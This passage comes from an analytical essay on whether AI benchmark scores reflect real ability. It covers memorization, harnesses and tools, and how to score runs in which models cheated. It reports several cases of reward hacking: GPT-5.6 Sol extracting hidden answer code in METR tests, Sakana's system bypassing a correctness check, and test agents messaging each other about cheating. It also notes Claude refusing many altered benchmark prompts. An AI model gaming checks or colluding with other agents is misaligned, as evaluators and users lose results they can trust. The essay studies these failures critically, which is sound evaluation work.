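New test images from the same sources would not have exposed this shortcut, because they would have the same marks. The networks' score on such images would have been misleading even for a hospital that supplied training images, because every X-ray taken there would have the same lettering, whether or not the patient was ill.

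### Changing the questions

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized a test by writing a new one that is just as hard. GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, became a standard measure of mathematical reasoning, and by June 2024 the top models were scoring above 95%. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from any language model, and called the new set GSM1k.

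Harder problems could also explain a lower score on GSM1k, so the team checked the new problems against the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

The worst models did 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But memorizing some of the test had not stopped them from learning arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had also seen the old problems but could solve new ones anyway. Their evidence is that Mistral's largest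 model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates so that a computer could fill in new names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. Many people took these results as proof that language models could not reason.

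The evidence on changed names and numbers was weaker than it looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated that comparison and found a statistically significant drop in only 40% of the models tested. Nine versions of Google's Gemma model all did worse on the changed problems, by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points, but none of the drops was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. All nine answered the same problems, so they may all have dropped because the original 100 were slightly easier than the average variant.

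When a model scores lower on reworded questions, memorization of the originals isn't always the reason. Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande puzzles, and every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. But they found that memorization had very little effect on the scores. The rewording also moved the blank to the end of the sentence, which changed how they calculated a model's choice, and this may explain some of the drop.

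*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Leading models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Models with openly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some changes. The changes left the mathematics intact, and some of the failures came from how the models split text into pieces, so the results are at least as much about fragile reading as about memory.

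*MemoReason* (2026) isolates the effect of memory better. It gives models a document to reason about, then replaces the real names in it with invented ones. For questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented version. For questions whose answers stayed the same, only three did. We would expect this if models read the document but also get some help from what they already know about the real people and places.

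On school arithmetic, the drops had nearly vanished for the leading models by 2024, partly because those models were already close to full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. On harder material, the drops remain and are often large for weaker models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reviews work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who reported a drop of up to 52% when they altered numbers. These studies used different questions and different models, so their figures don't form a trend line. Still, they make it hard to argue that the best current models get their scores on reasoning tests mainly by reciting answers.

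### Recalling an answer and recalling a method

People also rely on memory and cues, so a rule that disqualified every answer drawing on memory or quick association would disqualify most human experts. Anyone who works out 47 × 86 on paper is recalling single-digit products and a procedure learned at school, and nobody calls that cheating. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance is not a worse doctor for it. The Winograd puzzles were meant to be so easy that readers would not notice the ambiguity, so people probably don't solve them by deliberate reasoning.

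This is a good objection to banning memory altogether, but uses of memory still differ. One GSM8k problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. If the letters had four pages, a system that had memorized the answer would still give 624, while one that had memorized the method would give 832. Now suppose the letters have three pages again, but each needs a stamp and James has only 100 stamps for the year. The old method still gives 624, but the right answer is 300, and a system can find it only if it detects that the method no longer fits.

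*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the first kind of change. It alters one number in a problem the model has already solved and checks whether the model repeats the old answer. This is more informative than a drop in the average score because a repeated answer suggests that the model recalled it instead of working it out. Huang and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to competition problems in their MATH-Perturb test and found that models sometimes applied a familiar method to a problem it no longer suited, as students also do.

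Recalling a method and applying it correctly counts as reasoning even on the strict view that reasoning means applying rules exactly. Lawrence and Maasch hold that view in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025), and they allow the rules to be learned from data or supplied by someone else. They call a system that behaves like a reasoner without a valid internal process a "reasoning zombie", and they accept that zombies will be good enough for some uses.

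A model can reach a right answer by a bad method. Ananya reports that when Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked earlier GPT models' multiplication step by step, the final answer was sometimes right although the steps were completely wrong. People do this too, but apparently less often. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* discusses *ConceptARC*, a set of visual puzzles on which people who gave a correct answer stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for AI models.

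A model that solves problems with a recalled method should meet a milestone such as "can solve school mathematics problems", but one that recalls the answers should not. Examiners can enforce this largely by changing the numbers in the problems, without looking inside the model. To test whether a system can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, they need to change the problems so that the usual method fails.

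### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Memorized answers are harder to rule out when a test comes from real work that is already public. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, then writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. AI developers widely used the benchmark to announce progress in coding until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting it.

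One reason was that the hidden tests were often unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that was not in the task description.

The other reason was memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled which version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

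These recitations prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how often they used them during the test, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points memory had added. The two faults also make each other worse. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks. A model with no memory of the answers that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. That ceiling is approximate, because a model may pass some of the faulty tasks by luck, but a score well above it would be better evidence of memory than of skill.

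People read SWE-bench scores as a sign of whether a model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Remembering a project's release notes makes a model more useful to that project, as it does a programmer, but release notes don't describe fixes that haven't been made.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some had unfair tests like those in the older benchmark, while others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers would write specifically to test models.

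## Do tools, special test software and extra computation count?

Besides what it has memorized, a model can get outside help from a calculator, a notebook, software written for the test, or more time to compute. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden puzzle games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

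A simple rule for such cases would be to allow help if it will also be available when people use the system and if nobody built it from knowledge of the test. Under this rule, a bookkeeping exam would still allow calculators, but not one with the exam's answers stored in it. The rule works well for some real disputes but badly for others.

### Brute force and efficiency

The puzzles go back to 2019, when François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how well it does any particular task. In the accompanying test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so answers to earlier puzzles don't help. Two people who tried the original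 hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. It searched through combinations of simple hand-coded operations, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Most entries worked similarly for the next three years. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the result as 43%, at a cost of $40,000.

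The 2020 program fails the candidate rule because people chose its operations with these puzzles in mind. Greenblatt's system is harder to dismiss because it relied mostly on a general-purpose language model and a great deal of computing, both of which anyone can buy. Chollet would object that intelligence is a matter of efficiency, so a system that blindly tries many options is less intelligent than one that quickly works out what is going on.

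This is partly a matter of definition, and people who define intelligence differently needn't accept it. But wasteful search also matters in practice, because success that depends on it may stop when the problems get a little bigger. Someone can open a four-digit bicycle lock by trying all 10,000 combinations, but in practice the same method would fail on a ten-digit lock, which has ten billion. Someone who had worked out how the owner chooses numbers might open both.

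### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, includes efficiency in its score. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished it. At launch, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%.

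For each level that a system completes, the scorer divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count more than early ones. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, so that one lucky exploit can't raise the whole average.

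A score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person would get. OpenAI estimated from the logs of human players that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, since unfinished levels earn nothing and extra moves lower the score.

ARC-AGI-3's score counts only moves in the game, not reasoning steps or tool calls. Several entries on the community leaderboard take advantage of this by writing a working copy of the game as a computer program and planning inside the copy, so only the moves they finally make in the real game count. Chollet could reasonably argue that building such a copy is exactly the kind of understanding he wants to test. But the scoring rule means that ARC-AGI-3 measures how much *experience* a system needs, and a system can still use enormous amounts of computation on each move.

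ARC Prize reports computing costs separately, and its *Official Testing Policy* limits a single run to $10,000. All twelve published Astra runs cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791, so ARC Prize evidently did not enforce the limit for them.

### Software made for the test

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It said it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into building special software around it.

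The foundation had good evidence that special software could make scores misleading. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation also released its own harness, a small version of Block's lookup machine that fits easily on a laptop and scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

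*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes software built with knowledge of the test games from software built for games of this type. This distinction improves on the candidate rule. Replaying recorded moves gives no evidence about how a system would do on any other game. Software built for ARC-style games in general can still show that a system can handle new ones if the test games are hidden, though it may show nothing about other work.

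The foundation's yearly competition rewards the second sort of engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open-source language model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent tested guesses about each game with short bursts of moves, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and credits the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any one component. The system can clearly play unfamiliar ARC games, but its score is evidence about the whole system Frieder built, and much weaker evidence about the language model inside it.

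A model can also learn about a test in training, which a rule about tools doesn't cover. ARC-AGI puzzles encode colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC-AGI-2, its prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colour code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Training on a million similar puzzles could give a developer much the same advantage as special software, but an outsider would see only a high score from a model without such software.

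### One model, two harnesses

The ban on special software had an awkward side effect. In July 2026, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of it as well. In effect, the model had to work out the game again at each turn.

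OpenAI switched on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In replies quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly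 report the settings and the cost.

This is very nearly the candidate rule, and ARC Prize has since put it into practice by reporting two results. One uses the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses the provider adapter, which carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next and relies on the provider's own compaction to handle long conversations.

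| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except Claude's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness, but Claude scored 81.2% with the standard one, so the higher figure presumably comes from the adapter.

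ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The choice of harness can change which model wins, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and loses to it in the second. Identical conditions can still be unfair, because they may suit some models better than others.

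### Which Astra score counts?

Astra scored higher with the adapter while using less computation. Its best run with the adapter cost $18,817, against $26,098 for its best run with the standard harness. Where Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word-fragments that models read and write) and took less than a third of the time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", which is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at the highest setting. Without the adapter, Astra seems to have spent much of the extra computation working out the same things again.

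The comparison with people also supports using the adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to give humans and machines the same procedure as far as possible. Its human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but it now says Astra has passed human parity on this measure.

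Astra cost much more per game than the human testers did. The hidden set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The difference matters to an employer deciding whom to hire, but it has little bearing on whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game from a few moves.

Under the candidate rule, 99.9% is the score that counts, because any developer can use the adapter's features and OpenAI did not make them for the test. TNW objects that an "assembled system" earned the score while OpenAI sells a model, but concedes that the features are documented and open to any developer.

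Its complaint about the publicity is stronger. Many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still an enormous improvement for two months. A rule about which help counts is of little use unless people apply it to both sides of a comparison.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. A program that a model writes for itself during the test is hardly an unfair advantage, since nobody supplied it in advance and the model could do the same in real work. However, PRO-LONG's makers had early access to ARC-AGI-3, so the harness itself may reflect knowledge of the test. ARC Prize treats the results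 as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which seems right.

Retries need the same care. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a stronger model to rerun every game on which their first model scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this. A company could do the same in practice whenever it can tell that the first attempt went badly, but if only the examiner knows the score, choosing the better attempt gives the system help it won't have in ordinary use.

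### The olympiad under other rules

The mathematical olympiad is harder for the candidate rule because a medal compares a system with people. The experts who translated the problems into Lean for DeepMind's silver-level system in 2024 worked from the actual questions, so their help was specific to the test. That hardly matters to a mathematician who already writes in Lean and who may be willing to wait up to three days for a useful proof. The result supports the claim that the system could prove olympiad-level statements once someone had formalized them, but not the claim that it would have won a silver medal, because students get nine hours and no help formalizing the problems.

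The gold-level systems of 2025 needed no translators and kept to the students' time limit. But a time limit restricts a machine's computation much less than a student's. Terence Tao explained this that July by imagining a team leader who keeps changing the conditions. The leader might give the students several days per question, or rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The students might get textbooks and computer algebra, or work together while the leader steers them away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Tao thought that students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these conditions.

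One of Tao's variations keeps the official time limit of four and a half hours but puts the students in an expensive time-acceleration machine, where they experience months or years of work. Running many lines of reasoning in parallel is similar because it also fits more work into the same official time.

The candidate rule would count the olympiad hints in the instructions of DeepMind's 2025 system as software made for this kind of test. A fair comparison with people might well allow them, because human contestants spend years collecting such hints from their coaches. The rule also allows any amount of parallel computation that customers can also buy, which a fair comparison might not. The rule is designed to predict what a system will do in use. But a claim to match a gold medallist also depends on the contest's conditions, which are part of what "gold" means, so a system that works under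 different conditions needs a separate description.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested what reasoning models could do without tools. *The Illusion of Thinking* used four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

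On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Many readers concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

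Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credited an AI model as co-author. Lawsen argued that the models ran out of space. They could write at most 64,000 tokens, and the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move. Lawsen also objected that the models got zero for failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, it is impossible to get everyone across under the puzzle's rules.

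Both faults were real, but neither explains the whole collapse. The models were already failing almost completely at ten disks, where a full answer would take perhaps 10,000 tokens and fit easily within the token limit. They also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

Simple slips may explain more of it. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, its chance of completing 31 moves is 0.999³¹, or about 97%. For 1,023 moves it is about 36%, and for 32,767 it is practically zero. The score can therefore fall steeply without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. A fair reply is that a good reasoner notices slips, and that the river-crossing failures came far too early for slips to explain them.

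Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they did so correctly. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) followed this up by giving models a code interpreter and a scratchpad. With suitable tools, the reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty.

A code interpreter easily passes the candidate rule, because working programmers have one and nobody invented it for the Tower of Hanoi. So the results with tools count towards the claim that these models could solve such puzzles in practical use. They don't refute Apple's narrower finding that models of early 2025 were poor at carrying out long procedures unaided, because the interpreter did the work that Apple was testing. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may just remember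 the program. Much of the dispute would have gone away if both sides had stated whether they were testing what models can do unaided or what they can do with tools.

### When a tool hides a missing ability

The candidate rule accepts any help that will be available later. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human cognition into ten broad abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. The worst gap is in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what is learned.

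Developers can make this gap hard to see. A model with a long context window (the text it can take in at once) can reread everything so far, so it seems to remember over an afternoon. Web search can similarly hide unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a brittle impression of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience.

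An employee who can't form new memories but keeps an excellent notebook may do as well as anyone on the first day. After a year, reading the notebook would take most of the morning, and it would lack much of what colleagues had picked up without noticing. An employer who took the first day's work as proof of a normal memory would be wrong, even though the notebook is always available and nobody made it for a test.

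The provider adapter is a notebook of this sort. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a perfect score with the adapter should earn no credit for long-term memory, and that seems correct. It should still earn credit for working out unfamiliar games, because the games test that ability and the adapter contains no advice on how to play them.

It is less clear that a workaround must always count as one. People rely on notebooks too, and the boundary between a model and the software around it keeps changing. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Outsiders first used it as an add-on to existing models, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If the next generation of models includes compaction, it would be odd to start counting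 the same behaviour as a real ability only on the day of release.

To test whether the workaround still hides a gap, an examiner could give the system a job that lasts for weeks and depends on small things it learned at the start, then see whether it does as well as a person with an ordinary memory. ARC-AGI-3's games are too short to test this with either harness, because people who finished one took a median of about eight minutes.

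## How should a run be scored when the system cheated?

An examiner can decide before a test whether to allow a calculator or a memory feature, but usually discovers cheating only afterwards, when the run is already among the results. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, published three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same runs and differed only in how METR counted the ones in which the model had cheated.

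### How METR fits a time horizon

Each estimate is a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the lengths come from timing professionals who completed the tasks. The model tries each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

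METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. When t is twice h, p is 33% if b is 1 and 41% if b is 0.5. The fitted h and b are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

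One curve has to fit the results on all the tasks, so results on very short tasks can change a time horizon of many hours. METR showed this by altering the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

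The long end of the curve is based on very little data. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31; the other lengths are estimates. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one run, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

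METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Dropping those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that counting the runs as successes put the horizon beyond 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

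Sol's ranking against its rivals also depends on this choice. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol is behind Mythos Preview on the 11.3-hour estimate but may be far ahead on the other two.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depends too much on which runs METR recognises as cheating and how it then treats them. The 270-hour figure is far longer than the longest task in the suite, and dropping the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure might have been different under other instructions.

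METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That was a reasonable judgement without a usable result from its main test. But a trend helps predict how capable a typical new model will be, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is exceptional.

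### How a few runs can move the horizon

An invented example shows why the estimates vary so widely. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula makes (t/h)ᵇ equal to the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the one-hour tasks and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the 16-hour tasks. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 cancels h and leaves 16ᵇ = 6, so b is about 0.65. Since (1/h)ᵇ = 0.25, hᵇ = 4 and h is about 8.5 hours.

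Suppose the model made 100 attempts at the 16-hour tasks and cheated in 20 of the 60 failures. If the examiner relabels those 20 as successes, the success rate on long tasks rises to 60%. Then 16ᵇ drops to 2.67, b drops to about 0.35, and the horizon becomes about 50 hours.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 of 100 | 8.5 hours |
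| Drop | 40 of 80 | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 60 of 100 | 50 hours |

Relabelling a fifth of the long runs makes the horizon about six times as long, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The curve is flatter and now crosses 50% at a length for which there are no test tasks. The model cheated only on the long tasks, so the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is one hour under all three treatments. A milestone set at 80% reliability would not have been affected here.

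### What each treatment measures

Scoring cheating as failure measures how often a model, left to itself, does the task it was given. An employer would want to know this, since a program that only appears to work is useless. The rule also removes a developer's reason to tolerate cheating. A regulator would likewise fail a car whose maker cheated on its emissions test, even if the car could have passed without cheating.

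Scoring a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because a model may take an available shortcut even when it could have done the work. If the milestone is meant to warn of danger, underestimating ability is a worse error than overestimating it. The score isn't a guaranteed minimum either, because any cheating that the examiners miss still counts as success.

If cheating runs count as successes, the score measures how often the model gets past the check. Anyone who relies on a similar check to accept a model's work should want that figure. But a time horizon calculated this way credits the wrong ability. Suppose a task takes an expert 20 hours, but the same expert might find the answer in a badly protected file in 30 minutes. If a model took the answer from that file, the formula would still record a success at 20 hours, because that is how long the honest route takes.

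Dropping the runs where the model cheated makes a strong assumption about how it would have done without cheating. In the example, the model solved half of the other 80 tasks, so dropping the 20 runs gives the same 16-hour horizon as assuming it would have honestly solved half of those 20. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have solved fewer. If it would have solved only one in ten, the horizon should be about 9.5 hours, much closer to the result of counting the runs as failures than to 16 hours.

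Some evidence suggests that models cheat mainly when stuck. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark cheated on a large scale and exchanged messages about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, though that group made up only 22% of the benchmark. METR's tasks are different, but if Sol also cheated mainly when stuck, the 71-hour estimate is too high, and its huge interval doesn't account for that error.

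If only one number can be published, counting cheating runs as failures is therefore the best default for a claim about useful work. Fixing the task and running it again is better, because it shows whether the model can do the work without the shortcut. In its last suite update, METR changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Until someone does the reruns, readers need both the estimate that counts cheating runs as failures and the one that counts them as successes, along with the number of cheating runs and the tasks on which they occurred.

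### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels. Kernels are small programs that run a neural network's basic operations on a graphics chip. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library.

Outsiders who examined the kernels found that some were bogus. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and began revising its results.

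An outcome criterion is enough to reject these kernels, and no mechanism criterion is needed. Sakana claimed that its system produced faster programs that did the same job. These kernels passed the test but gave wrong answers, so they didn't do the job.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, shows how much such flaws can add to measured speedups. The team ran a new version of its system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for this kind of work, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 1.49 times, a real but much smaller gain. Excluding a flawed task from every run also avoids one problem with METR's second estimate, because which results remain no longer depends on whether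 the system cheated.

When a system makes many attempts at each problem, scorers can also discard the attempts in which it cheated and use the best one left. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If a review found that it had gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest, until they accepted one or ran out. This method finds the system's best legitimate result, which is what someone looking for a fast kernel needs. It wouldn't suit a time horizon, which depends on how often a model succeeds.

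### A valid task and a valid check

Sakana's check was faulty, but a test can also fail when its check works correctly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish these two kinds of failure in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for testing agents. A test has *outcome validity* if a positive result means that the agent completed the task. It has *task validity* if an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure.

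KernelBench lacked outcome validity. Its checker ran each kernel on inputs with different values but never varied their shape or memory layout, so a kernel that worked for only one shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined Sakana's kernels and found that the test had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

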